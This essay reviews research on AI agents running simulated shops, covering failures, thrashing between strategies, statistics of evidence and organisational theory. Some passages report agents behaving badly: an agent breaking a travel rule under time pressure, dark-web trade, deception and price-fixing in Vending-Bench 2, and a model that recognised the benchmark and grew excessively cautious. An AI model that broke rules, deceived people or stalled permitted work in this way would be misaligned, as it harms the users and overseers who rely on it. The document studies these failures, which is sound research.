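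*Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters, von Recum and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly what happens when an agent's business starts losing money. Many of the agent-run companies in its simulated supply chain went bankrupt. Financial pressure could change which tools the agents chose and how often they used them, and the available ways to recover were often harmful, such as illegal trade on the dark web. However, an agent that turns to crime to recover its losses has changed strategy only once, so the finding doesn't show that it would keep switching.

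The newest results show another kind of failure, excessive caution. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had come only twelfth on Vending-Bench 2. The model recognised the benchmark and even recalled details from the original paper. It suspected a trap when a supplier went bankrupt, and it treated customer complaints as exam questions. It bargained weakly and placed only small orders, so it never qualified for wholesale prices. The suspicion had some basis, because the benchmark does include dishonest suppliers, but making the model commit more firmly to such a cautious strategy would only prolong the problem.

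### Neglect in a simulated supermarket

The revised version of RetailBench comes closer to measuring why agents fail. Zhang and colleagues had seven models run a supermarket for up to 180 days, with 96 products and five possible suppliers for each. Each agent started with 30,000 and paid 600 a day in rent. The paper reports each model's longest-surviving run, so typical runs may have been worse. Even in these runs, only DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 reached day 180. Kimi K2.6 lasted 130 days, and the other four failed between days 58 and 73.

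Among the agents, GPT-5.5 finished with the highest net worth, 24,351, which was still less than its starting budget. A hand-written policy reached 131,510. It picked the two historically most profitable products in each category, set the price that had earned the most in past sales, always bought from the best-quality supplier, and reordered when stock ran low. It never reconsidered these rules. It also had information that the agents lacked, including the true quality of each supplier and the effect of each news story, so its result isn't a fair measure of what commitment alone can achieve.

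The gap in final net worth also exaggerates the difference in trading performance, because both shops paid the same rent, which came to 108,000 over 180 days. To finish where they did, GPT-5.5 must have earned about 102,000 before rent and the hand-written policy about 210,000. The agent therefore earned roughly half as much as the policy before rent, although its final net worth was less than a fifth of the policy's.

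Zhang and colleagues trace much of the shortfall to products that the agents ignored. The hand-written policy reordered or repriced 38 products on an average day, while the agents did so for between 1 and 8. To see whether this mattered, the researchers listed each day's ten best-selling products, along with any that had run out, and checked whether the agent had acted on them that day or in the three days before. DeepSeek-V4-Pro missed the fewest of these cases, at 33%, and the worst model missed 88%.

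GPT-5.5 was better at noticing problems than at following up its own changes. It left only 0.4% of stockouts, returns and expired products unattended in the following week, about the same as the hand-written policy, though just looking up the product counted as attention. But it acted again within a week on only 44% of the products it had changed.

The low follow-up rates suggest that the agents' main problem was neglect rather than excessive change, which would have made them return to the same products too often. A low rate isn't always a fault, though, since a product with a good price and plenty of stock can be left alone. DeepSeek-V4-Pro followed up much more often than GPT-5.5 but finished with less than half of GPT-5.5's net worth.

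The agents also consistently favored the cheapest suppliers. Across all runs, they bought from the cheapest supplier 55.6% of the time and from the best one 21.5% of the time, close to the 20% expected from picking at random among the five suppliers for each product. The simulator hid the quality scores, but agents could have estimated them from return rates and customer ratings. They kept buying cheap goods even though these led to more returns and worse reviews.

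The agents could still have been switching erratically between prices. GPT-5.5's prices differed by an average of 17.9% from the level that past sales suggested was most profitable, compared with 2.0% for the hand-written policy. But an agent that always charged 18% too much would get the same score as one that alternated between 18% too much and 18% too little. The first version of the paper found that the agents' written plans were unstable from day to day, but the revised version doesn't report how often the agents reversed a price change.

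### Fading effort and false beliefs in MerchantBench

MerchantBench runs for twice as long, 365 simulated days. Shi and colleagues tested eight models with two scaffolds, ReAct and Hermes, running each combination three times for a total of 48 runs. ReAct gives the model little more than the shop's own tools, while Hermes adds planning, memory and the ability to write reusable procedures. Every shop started with RMB 2,000 in cash and could list 50 products, and the agent could act every 12 hours.

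Qwen3.7-Max with Hermes did best of the 16 pairings of model and scaffold, finishing with RMB 59,460 on average. This was 27.3% of the RMB 217,610 that the three human participants averaged in the same simulation. A simple rule-based program made RMB 24,480, beating six of the pairings. It changed its product range constantly but always by the same rule, removing any product that had gone a week without a sale or had supplier trouble and using keywords from the daily market report to find replacements.

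Many of the agents gradually stopped acting. With ReAct, Qwen3.7-Max acted in 68% of its decision windows in the first quarter of the year but only 23% in the last. In one run, Kimi K2.6 with Hermes concluded on day 104 that the store couldn't recover, then took no action in 355 of the remaining 523 windows. The people stayed active all year, but activity alone wasn't enough. GPT-5.6 Sol with ReAct was almost as active and finished with only RMB 40,890.

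Other agents stayed with a false belief. In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 decided that removing weak products would send more customers to the remaining ones, and it cut its range from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322. In the simulator, demand for each product is independent, so removing one does nothing for the others. Better note-taking might not have helped. Across its three runs with this scaffold, the model made 261 memory entries, in which it kept dated hypotheses marked as validated or rejected, but those marks were only as reliable as the tests behind them.

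The closest that MerchantBench comes to thrashing is a run in which Qwen3.7-Max repriced 40 products after an early bad review cut the store's rating to three stars. The rating did matter, because in this simulator a drop from four stars to three reduces demand by 20%. However, the published formula shows how fragile an early rating is. A new store starts at 4.0, with a weight equal to 20 ordinary orders. One bad review scores 1.0 and counts double, so if it is the first result to arrive, the rating becomes:

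(20 × 4.0 + 2 × 1.0) / 22 = 3.73

That is just below the 3.80 needed for four stars. Three normal orders, each scoring 4.5, would bring the rating back to 3.82. GPT-5.6 Sol responded to a similar problem by lowering prices only on proven products that had caused no trouble, to collect normal orders faster. Qwen3.7-Max had the same reasonable idea, but it changed most of the shop in response to a single customer. This is an overreaction to little evidence, and it would become thrashing if the agent reversed the price changes after the next review.

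The human participants were more disciplined in revising their choices, returning to cheaper products only where a more expensive one had disappointed. The average wholesale price of their listings still rose from RMB 43–53 in the first three months to RMB 59–91 in the last three. With about 49 products on sale at a time, they could test a new price range without changing the whole shop. GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.6 barely moved to more expensive products.

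The participants also handled failures selectively. When a popular product caused too many refunds, they removed it and searched for a similar one from another listing to keep meeting the demand. Only three people took part, with one run each, so their average is a rough benchmark. Still, they explored more than most of the agents and made better use of what they found.

### Trading accounts and small samples

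Trading should make thrashing easier to detect, because a broker records every change of position. In Alpha Arena, which Nof1.ai launched in late 2025, language models traded with real money. Zhang and colleagues cite it as evidence that agents often fail to keep a coherent strategy over long periods. But a falling balance can't establish this, because an agent can also lose money by sticking to a bad bet.

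Suppose two trading agents each turn $10,000 into $8,500. The first buys once, pays $10 in fees and loses $1,490 when the price falls. The second switches 70 times between betting on a rise and betting on a fall, pays $20 each time and loses $100 on price movements. Fees account for less than 1% of the first agent's loss and 93% of the second's. High fees alone don't establish thrashing, because a consistent strategy of frequent trading could also produce them. An investigator would also need to know what the second agent had learned before each reversal.

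Agents often fail to explore enough in other simulations too. In OdysseyArena (2026), 38 of 47 failed runs by one model showed limited exploration and 13 showed repeated invalid actions, so at least four runs had both problems. An agent with limited exploration tries too few options, whereas a thrashing agent may try many but abandon each one too soon.

Agents running real businesses often have too little data for anyone to judge their strategies. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models invent their own businesses and compete to earn real profits. One business, a website selling same-day funeral programmes, had made two sales and lost $503. Another, which offered next-day translations, had made one sale and lost $104. One or two sales can't show that an agent was right to keep its idea or to drop it.

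The table sets the main failures in each simulation beside the nearest thing to thrashing that its researchers describe.

| Benchmark | Main failures | Nearest sign of thrashing |
|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench | Misread deliveries, followed by fixation on an imaginary crisis | One agent starts looking for a new site after a wrong diagnosis |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Scams, weak bargaining, excessive caution, sustained deception | Fable 5 rejects price-fixing and later considers proposing it |
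| RetailBench (revised) | Neglected products, preference for cheap suppliers | None reported; price reversals not counted |
| MerchantBench | Fading activity, giving up, persistent false beliefs | Qwen3.7-Max reprices 40 products after one bad review |
| OdysseyArena | Limited exploration, repeated invalid actions | None in these two categories |

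## Judging a strategy on too little evidence

An agent running a shop with daily sales has more evidence than one running a website with two sales, but ordinary variation in takings can still mislead it for months. In a hypothetical shop, daily takings average $100 under strategy A (low prices) and $90 under strategy B (high prices), with a standard deviation of $30 under both.

If those takings follow a bell curve, A earns less than B's $90 average on 37% of days. Suppose the agent tries the other strategy the morning after any day below $95, which is halfway between the two averages. It then switches after 43% of its days on A and 57% of its days on B. Overall it switches on 49% of days, about as often as if it tossed a coin each morning, and it spends only 57% of its days on the better strategy. Each explanation in its log still sounds reasonable, because every switch follows a disappointing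 day.

### How many days the agent needs

Suppose instead that the agent tries each strategy for one day and keeps the one that earned more. The gap between the two days averages $10. Luck on both days affects the gap, so its variance is 30² + 30² = 1,800 and its standard deviation is about $42.43. The chance that A comes out ahead is:

Φ(10 / 42.43) = Φ(0.236) ≈ 0.59

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The agent therefore picks the better strategy 59% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Comparing two days of each strategy, as the thrashing shop did, raises this to only 63%.

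A proper test has to meet two conditions. If the strategies really earn the same, the agent should wrongly declare A better only 5% of the time (a one-sided 5% error rate). If A really earns $10 more, the agent should detect this 80% of the time (80% power). NIVEDI's *Sample Size Calculator*, from an Indian veterinary research institute, gives the standard formula for the number of days needed under each strategy:

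n = 2(z₁ + z₂)²σ² / Δ²

σ is the standard deviation and Δ is the difference worth detecting. z₁ is 1.645, which a standard bell-curve variable exceeds 5% of the time, and z₂ is 0.842, which it exceeds 20% of the time. For the shop:

n = 2 × (1.645 + 0.842)² × 30² / 10² ≈ 111.3

Rounded up, that is 112 days of each strategy, or 224 days in all. When each strategy is averaged over n days, the measured gap has a standard deviation of σ√(2/n). The measured gap must exceed 1.645 of these standard deviations to count as evidence, and the true gap must be 0.842 standard deviations above that threshold for this to happen 80% of the time. Setting Δ to the sum, 2.487 of these standard deviations, and solving for n gives the formula.

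The calculation is valid only if the agent runs the test once, at the end. An agent that repeats the test every evening and acts on the first positive result has many chances to get a false positive, so its real error rate is well above 5%.

### Reacting to a single failure

Some current models change their choice of strategy after one bad result, even when they have a record of hundreds of earlier results. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested 11 models on 256 simulated tasks, each with a choice of two tools. A log covered 180 to 365 past runs of each tool. The better tool had worked 80–93% of the time and the worse one 50–70%. In the latest run, the better tool had failed by chance. The model wrote a lesson from that failure, and a fresh session of the same model read the lesson and the log before choosing a tool for the next run.

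One more failure should hardly matter when a tool has succeeded in 204 of 240 runs, because it lowers the success rate only from 85.0% to 84.6%. Yet the models chose the worse tool in an average of 11.6% of cases after reading the lesson, compared with 0.4% after reading an irrelevant note. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose it, and one of Opus's lessons read, "One failure is expected variance". Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time.

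Not all of these choices were clear mistakes, because a recent failure can be a sign that a tool has just broken. The lesson's effect was 4.2 percentage points when the log included a statement that failures were independent, compared with 18.1 when it did not. Changing the instructions for writing lessons also reduced bad choices. The rate fell to 7.5% when Nakayashiki told the models to judge a decision by what was known beforehand, and to 3.1% with an instruction that was the same for successes and failures and allowed the model to recommend no change.

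Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, found a similar overreaction when five models chose laboratory experiments in batches. The models changed their beliefs about which options were best more than the new data justified, most of all after the first batch. But they kept choosing experiments close to those they had already tried, so overreacting to data doesn't always lead to erratic choices. Too little evidence can even lead agents to stick with one choice. Agents in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) settled on a partner within a few rounds, sometimes the worse one. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), older models at low-randomness settings rarely switched after a loss.

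An agent can find out how noisy its results are by running the same option twice. In *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026), an agent improving prompts retested its best candidate and got a score 4.2 points lower. It concluded that it should trust only consistent gains of 3 to 5 points.

### Deming's funnel

Reacting to noise can make results worse even when each correction is small and points towards the target. The statistician W. Edwards Deming demonstrated this by dropping marbles through a funnel onto a paper target. According to the Deming Institute, he devised the experiment to show the harm of "tampering", his term for changing a process without first studying why its results vary.

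Quality America's *tampering effects and diagnosis* lists Deming's four rules for aiming the funnel. The best rule for a stable process is to aim the funnel at the target and leave it there. Another rule, which sounds more responsible, is to correct for each error. If the marble lands 3 cm to the right of the target, the operator moves the funnel 3 cm to the left of its last position.

Suppose the funnel is at position aₖ for drop k, measured from the target, and chance moves the marble by a further eₖ. The marble lands at:

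zₖ = aₖ + eₖ

The operator then moves the funnel by −zₖ, so its next position is:

aₖ₊₁ = aₖ − zₖ = −eₖ

The next marble therefore lands at:

zₖ₊₁ = eₖ₊₁ − eₖ

If each chance movement is independent and has variance σ², the variance of the landing point is σ² + σ² = 2σ², twice what it would be if the operator had done nothing. The aim had no fault to correct, so each adjustment only adds the chance error of the last drop to that of the next.

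Deming's two remaining rules do more damage. If the operator always moves the funnel to the opposite side of the target from the last marble, the marbles land in wider and wider swings. If the operator always places it over the last marble, they drift away from the target. Reshef, in *Tampering with a System vs. System Improvement*, says the swinging process "explodes". Under either rule, the variance after k drops is kσ².

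People make the same mistake without being given a rule. The Deming Institute's *Impact of Process Tampering on Variation (Experiment)* describes a catapult demonstration in which volunteers who adjusted their aim as they saw fit produced the widest spread of shots. Holding the catapult still and launching the same way each time reduced the spread. A shop agent that cuts prices after every slow day and raises them after every busy one is making much the same kind of adjustment.

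Constant correction is not always tampering, however. Macgregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, objects that the experiment's conditions are uncommon in continuous process industries, where active control has worked well for decades. Both views can be right, because the effect of correcting every error depends on ρ, the correlation between neighbouring chance movements. The resulting variance is 2σ²(1 − ρ), which is below σ² when ρ is greater than one half. A shopkeeper whose sales stay low throughout the school holidays can therefore learn something from yesterday's takings. Partial corrections are also much safer. When errors are independent, moving the funnel by a fifth of each error raises the variance by 11%, while correcting the whole error raises it by 100%.

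### Results that arrive late

More days of data don't help if the agent attributes them to the wrong strategy. Suppose a price change takes five days to show in sales, so each day's takings depend on the strategy in use five days earlier. To isolate the effect of the delay, assume strategy A always brings in exactly $100 a day and strategy B exactly $90. The shop has used B for weeks and tries A on day 1. Each evening, the agent keeps its strategy if takings rose and switches if they didn't.

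| Day | Strategy in use | Strategy that produced the takings | Takings | Decision for the next day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | $90 | Switch to B |
| 2 | B | B | $90 | Switch to A |
| 3 | A | B | $90 | Switch to B |
| 4 | B | B | $90 | Switch to A |
| 5 | A | B | $90 | Switch to B |
| 6 | B | A | $100 | Keep B |
| 7 | B | B | $90 | Switch to A |
| 8 | A | A | $100 | Keep A |
| 9 | A | B | $90 | Switch to B |
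| 10 | B | A | $100 | Keep B |

The agent decides to switch on seven of the ten evenings, although there is no noise. In its records, days with B average $94 and days with A average $92, so it concludes that B, the worse strategy, is better. A produced all three of the $100 days, but the agent credits two of them to B.

The agent could fix this by matching each day's takings with the strategy it used five days earlier. It would then see from the takings for days 6 to 10 that A earned $100 every time and B earned $90. But it has to know how long the delay is. Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman (2009), in *Effects of Feedback Delay on Learning*, simulated four ways of learning from experience and found that all four reliably reached the best solution when the decision-maker judged the delay correctly. Misjudging the delay slowed learning considerably, and in many cases the decision-maker wandered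 between options or settled on a poor one.

People struggle with delayed feedback too. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) had 26 people play a naval battle game, dividing five aircraft between attack and defence with advice from two AI systems. The players changed their approach more after bad games than after good ones, but they often blamed the wrong decision or the wrong adviser, so the changes had little to do with what had gone wrong. Delay can also discourage switching. In *Impact of Delays and Noise on Strategies and Performance*, an experiment with a simulated service firm, longer delays led most participants to settle on strategies that produced quick results but did worse in the long run.

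In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) tested 16 leading models as buyers for a simulated fruit and vegetable wholesaler. Each run lasted 90 days. In most runs, customers who received incomplete deliveries ordered less over the following weeks. The agent could prevent this by turning on a protection that bought missing goods locally at about 2.5 times the wholesale price.

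The researchers examined 323 of these runs, from nine of the models. In just 21.4% of them, the agent wrote that its own missed deliveries had caused orders to fall, and in just 3.7% it also protected every customer within three days of writing this. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 blamed outside demand on day 33 and didn't turn on the protection until day 71. These agents were reacting too slowly, not thrashing.

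A smaller open model, Qwen3.8-27B, provides a clearer case of switching too soon. After an incomplete delivery, a customer placed one normal order for onions. The model reversed its earlier analysis because of this order and issued 31 commands over two days to turn off protection. The missed deliveries that followed totalled 441 kg and cost an estimated $4,177 in future orders. The model reversed its protection decisions an average of 5.8 times per run before further training and once per run afterwards. Average profit rose by $1,489, but the gain is uncertain because its standard error was $1,133.

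### A clinical agent that kept overcorrecting

Small samples can also destabilise an agent that rewrites its own instructions. *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection* (Cagan, Fard and colleagues, 2026) examines Pythia, a system that searches clinical notes for a symptom. Pythia starts with a prompt containing only the symptom's name and uses the language model Llama 3.1 70B to classify each note. It then measures sensitivity, the share of real cases it found, and specificity, the share of notes without the symptom that it ruled out. If either is too low, other agents explain the errors and rewrite the prompt to catch more cases or exclude more false alarms.

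The researchers had 400 notes labelled by clinicians. They used 200 to develop the prompts and 200 to validate them, and ran seven iterations for each of three symptoms. The table gives validation results as F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall when a system misses cases or raises false alarms.

| Symptom | Share of notes | Iteration 1 | Iteration 7 | With a guiding agent | Best iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
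| Brain fog from Long COVID | 3% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| Chest pain | 12% | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Shortness of breath | 23% | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

For brain fog, sensitivity swung between 1.0 and 0.0. In iterations 3 and 6, the system found none of the cases, but its accuracy was still 95–97%. Only about six of the 200 validation notes described brain fog, so a system that ruled out brain fog in every note would be 97% accurate. An accuracy of 95% means ten mistakes, which could be all six cases missed and four false alarms.

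Six cases are also too few to judge a prompt. A prompt that finds half of all cases in the long run would find two or fewer out of six about a third of the time, and four or more equally often. But every iteration used the same notes, so random variation between batches of notes can't explain the swings. Cagan and colleagues describe a cycle of overcorrection, in which the system tightened the prompt to avoid false alarms, lost real cases, and became even less stable when it tried to recover them.

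They report that the instability was worse for rarer symptoms. Sensitivity did swing most for brain fog, but the F1 score fell by 45% for shortness of breath and by only 17% for chest pain, which was rarer.

Pythia already reverted to the previous prompt whenever a rewrite lowered the F1 score on the development notes. The researchers added a guiding agent, which told the system to abandon its current direction when results stopped improving. For brain fog, this produced the highest development score, 0.47, but a validation score of zero. Massachusetts General Hospital's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), a summary for general readers, says that the guiding agent intensified the oscillations. But the paper itself reports that oscillation on the development notes fell while overfitting, or learning details that don't carry over to new notes, grew worse.

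A selector agent, which let all seven iterations finish and then picked the one with the best development score, beat the guiding agent on brain fog and chest pain and tied with it on shortness of breath. It chose iteration 1 for all three symptoms, so it succeeded by discarding every later rewrite. This is modest evidence for choosing among past versions rather than steering each new one, because the brain fog comparison depends on about six validation cases and the selector missed a much better prompt in iteration 2.

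A stricter rule would accept only improvements that are unlikely to be luck. The depression-screening pipeline in *An Agentic LLM-Based Framework for Population-Scale Mental Health Screening* (2026) adopts a change only when the gain is statistically meaningful, and it never replaces a frozen version with a weaker one. With six positive cases, however, few changes to Pythia's prompt could have passed such a test.

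### When an agent can't wait 112 days

The hospital could score every prompt on the same notes, but a shop can't replay last month with different prices, and few owners would accept a 224-day test. But the 112-day figure applies to a $10 difference when strategies are tested from scratch, one at a time. Because the formula divides by Δ², doubling the difference cuts the required time to a quarter.

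| True difference per day | Days needed for each strategy | Chance that a one-day comparison is right |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 446 | 55% |
| $10 | 112 | 59% |
| $20 | 28 | 68% |
| $30 | 13 | 76% |
| $60 | 4 | 92% |

The formula is an approximation for large samples, so it slightly underestimates the shortest times. Even so, an agent can abandon a disastrous strategy within days, while confirming a small difference may take more than a year.

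Prior knowledge also shortens the test. If the shop has a year of records for strategy A, the agent needs only about 66 days of B to reach the same standard, assuming the market hasn't changed since the agent collected those records.

Testing both strategies at the same time can shorten the test even more. Suppose an owner has two similar branches and runs a different strategy in each. Weather, holidays and paydays affect both, so much of the noise cancels out when the agent compares their takings on the same day. If the branches' daily takings have a correlation of 0.8, the variance of the difference falls from 1,800 to 360, and the test takes 23 days. Part of any difference may come from the branches themselves, so the agent should first check how they compare under the same strategy.

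A parallel test can reveal a large difference quickly, as one run by Bansal and colleagues shows. On day 2, Gemini 4 Argon protected two of its six customers against incomplete deliveries. By day 10, the other four had cut their orders by 40–50%, while the protected two had not cut theirs. The agent extended protection to all six that morning. The delay did not distort the comparison, because the agent could see both groups' reactions over the same period.

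An agent can also accept weaker evidence. If it tried each strategy for 13 days and chose the one that earned more, it would be right 80% of the time. This doesn't guard against declaring a winner when there isn't one, but if the strategies earn the same, the agent loses little by picking either. How much testing is worthwhile depends on how long the shop will use the result, which is part of the wider problem of balancing exploration and reward.

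None of this justifies switching every day. If several weeks of careful comparison can't show which of two strategies is better, the difference is probably small, and staying with either one does little harm. In the invented shop, using the worse strategy loses $10 a day, while each switch costs $15.

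## Targets that no available strategy can meet

Waiting for more evidence helps only if at least one strategy can meet the agent's target. Suppose the shop's owner demands $150 a day, but strategy A averages $100 and strategy B averages $90. More data will confirm that both fall short, and an agent that drops any strategy that falls short will never settle on either.

The economist Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisficing" in 1956 for looking through options until one is good enough and then stopping. The result that counts as good enough is called the aspiration level. Simon had in mind people who lack the information or the capacity to calculate the best option. An agent that has to pick a strategy every morning can satisfice by keeping yesterday's strategy if it met the aspiration level and switching if it didn't. The agent needs to remember only yesterday's strategy and result,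 and the rule works well when one option nearly always succeeds and the other nearly always fails.

### How the target determines the switch rate

The shop's two strategies are much closer together than that. Daily takings vary by chance with a standard deviation of $30, so both strategies sometimes succeed and sometimes fail. If T is the daily target and takings follow a bell curve, the chances of missing it are:

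f_A = Φ((T − 100) / 30)

f_B = Φ((T − 90) / 30)

With a target of $80, A misses on 25.2% of its days and B on 36.9%. Over a long run the agent must leave A about as often as it returns, because it can't leave twice without coming back in between. If p is the share of days it spends on A, then:

p × f_A = (1 − p) × f_B

so that

p = f_B / (f_A + f_B)

The switch rate adds the days on which the agent leaves A to those on which it leaves B:

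p × f_A + (1 − p) × f_B = 2 × f_A × f_B / (f_A + f_B)

With the $80 target, the agent spends 59.4% of its days on A and switches on 30.0% of all days. It earns an average of $95.94 a day, pays $4.50 of that in switching costs (30.0% of $15), and keeps $91.44.

With a target of $150, A misses on 95.2% of its days and B on 97.7%. The agent now splits its time almost evenly between them and switches on 96.5% of days. Its average takings hardly change, at $95.06, but switching costs $14.47 a day and leaves $80.60. Keeping even the worse strategy, B, throughout would have netted $90 a day, and keeping A would have netted $100.

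| Daily target | Share of days on A | Switch rate | Net earnings per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 72% | 0.6% | $97 |
| $50 | 66% | 6% | $96 |
| $80 | 59% | 30% | $91 |
| $100 | 56% | 56% | $87 |
| $120 | 53% | 79% | $83 |
| $150 | 51% | 96% | $81 |

Any target above about $87 leaves this agent worse off than always using B would. That includes $100, which strategy A misses every other day even though it earns exactly that on average.

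Very low targets look best in the table because missing one is a fairly good sign that the agent is using B, the worse strategy. But long-run averages don't show how long an agent can stay on B before it misses. With a target of $20, an agent that starts on B will wait 102 days, on average, for the first miss that makes it try A. If the owner closes the shop after a season, the agent may never try A.

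A longer evaluation window lets the agent settle on a strategy when the target is $80, but not when it is $150. Suppose the agent compares its ten-day average with the target before deciding whether to switch. At $80, A misses in only 2% of windows and B in 15%, so the agent stays with A most of the time and nets about $99 a day. At $150, a ten-day average almost never reaches the target under either strategy. The agent therefore learns nothing it can act on and alternates every ten days for as long as the shop is open. It nets $93.50 a day because it pays for fewer switches.

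The other remedy is to lower the target. The economist Reinhard Selten developed a theory of how aspiration levels adjust from one period to the next. *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (2026) quotes his admission that the theory does not explain where the first level comes from. It also describes an experiment by Rosenfeld and Kraus (2009) in which students wrote programs to make economic decisions. None of the 98 programs calculated the exact best answer. Judges found that about three quarters stopped searching when they reached a good-enough result, and lowered that standard when the search went badly.

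Lowering the target to near the shop's average takings does not stop the agent from switching. If the agent moves its target a tenth of the way towards each day's takings, a target of $150 falls to within about $7 of the average in 20 days. But a target near the average works like the $95 cut-off in the earlier example, so the agent still switches on roughly every second day. To switch less often, it needs a target well below the average, a longer window, or both. If the owner has fixed the target, the agent may not have the authority to change it.

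### How organisations respond to missed targets

Companies face the same problem, and research on them is much older. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March argued that a firm starts searching for alternatives when results fall below its aspiration level, and stops when it finds something acceptable. The search begins close to the problem and to what the firm already does, and widens only if that fails. For example, a firm short of sales would try a small price cut before repositioning its whole range. Cyert and March also expected a firm's aspiration level to follow its own past results and those of comparable firms.

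According to INSEAD's *Performance is Not a Predictor of Change* (2020), the theory went largely untested for 30 years, until Henrich Greve returned to data on radio stations that he had gathered for an unrelated dissertation. The data covered stations' market shares and their changes of format, the type of programming a station offers, such as country music or news. In *Performance, Aspirations, and Risky Organizational Change* (1998), Greve compared each station's performance with its own past performance and with that of other stations. Stations became less likely to change format as they rose above these levels. Below them, performance made less difference. Stations doing badly were more likely to change format than stations doing well, but stations doing terribly were only slightly more likely to change than those doing badly.

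Greve later reported a similar asymmetry in a 2003 book that included his research on Japanese shipbuilders. High performers quickly cut their rate of change, while low performers raised theirs only slowly.

This is a much weaker reaction than the one in the shop calculation. A station that changes format has to replace its programmes and win a new audience, so it has good reason to tolerate some disappointing ratings. The shop agent can reverse its prices with one tool call. Nothing in the simple rule discourages switching either, which is why its switch rate reaches 96%. The radio data therefore support the direction of the effect, but don't show that organisations change strategy almost every time they miss a target.

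Daniel Levinthal and James March described the extreme case, called the failure trap, in *The Myopia of Learning* (1993). An organisation fails, searches for a new approach and changes to it, fails again, and searches again. Levinthal and March argued that the trap is hard to escape because most new ideas are bad, even good ones do poorly until people have practice with them, and aspirations fall more slowly than they rise.

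Even a modest target can make an agent abandon a good strategy that needs time to work. Suppose the shop has a third strategy that brings in $60 a day for two weeks, while customers get to know it, and $130 a day after that, making it easily the best of the three. With the usual daily variation and a target of $80, the agent has a 75% chance of dropping it after the first day. The chance that the agent keeps it for all 14 days is less than one in 200 million.

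In *MiniCorp* (2026), a simulated company run by AI agents faces a slow start of this kind. New products have no history of clicks or sales, so the marketplace ranks them low and few customers see them. One version of the firm received explicit long-term guidance and kept advertising despite poor early returns. It spent about $1,700 on advertising over 26 weeks and made $1,913 in gross profit after that expense. The version without guidance spent about $50 and lost $7. The experiment varied the instructions, not a numerical target, and measured continued spending, not switches between strategies. Still, the unguided firm's result is what the failure trap predicts for an agent that judges an investment by its first few weeks.

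Another line of research predicts the opposite reaction to pressure. In *Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (1981), Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton argued that a threat makes individuals, groups and organisations take in less information, concentrate control in fewer hands and fall back on familiar responses. Those responses can work against a familiar threat, but they do harm when the environment has changed and they no longer fit.

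The two theories apply to different situations. Search is more likely when a result is disappointing but repairable and the organisation has the resources to try something else, while rigidity is more likely when the organisation's survival is in doubt. *Low Performance, Firm Size, and Factory Expansion in the Shipbuilding Industry* (Audia and Greve, 2006) provides some support for this division. It measures risk-taking by factory expansion. As performance fell below aspirations, small shipbuilders became less willing to expand, but large ones, which could absorb a loss, did not. The paper also points out that most earlier studies averaged the effect of performance over good and bad years, which hides what happens below the target.

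On this account, a shop agent with months of cash left would switch erratically between strategies after missing a target, while one about to go bankrupt would keep to its routine or stop trying. The second case resembles the MerchantBench run in which Kimi K2.6 decided that its store couldn't recover and then mostly stopped acting. But these theories are about people, who have careers to protect and habits that took years to form, and it would take experiments to find out whether they apply to language models.

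### Experiments in which agents could quit

Researchers have put language models under pressure in many ways since 2025, mostly to see whether the models will break rules. Very few have counted how often the models change strategy, so the theory that pressure leads to thrashing has had little direct testing.

The largest experiment measured quitting in 84,540 trials of a task based on the marshmallow test, in which a child can have one sweet now or two later (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026, *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*). At each of 20 steps, the agent could take one point and end the trial or keep waiting for two points. The pressure came from the character the prompt assigned, such as a child or someone who craved sweets. The agents had no performance target and received no bad results.

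The agent took the early point in 14,025 trials, which is 16.6% of the total, although the paper gives 17.6%. Taking the point ended the trial, so each trial could contain at most one switch, and the design can't detect repeated switching.

The agents' stated reasons for quitting closely matched their assigned characters. Agents playing children cited impulse or craving in 53.8% of their early exits, compared with 18.7% for agents playing old people. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) reports that in a companion experiment with 19,200 trials of one model, almost every agent waited to the end when the prompt mentioned neither age nor craving. Much of the quitting was therefore probably role-play. However, requiring the agent to question itself before each decision raised the odds of quitting in any given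 minute by 42%, which does bear on stability.

### Experiments in which agents could break rules

An agent that can't reach a target honestly can also cheat, and most studies of pressure look for cheating. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) words the same performance target as either an expectation or a direct command and measures how often agents violate constraints. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) creates conflicts between a user's request and a rule. In one case, the user had to reach Tokyo by 09:00 and the rules banned flying. The agent checked the trains, found the fastest would arrive five hours late, and booked a flight "as an exception". When the request wasn't urgent, the agent refused.

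Across the tasks tested, GPT-4o complied with 71.1% of the constraints under low pressure and 54.5% under high pressure, while its success rate rose from 60.9% to 69.0%. The models are now old. The Tokyo example also shows a serious but orderly failure, in which the agent tried the permitted options and then broke a rule once.

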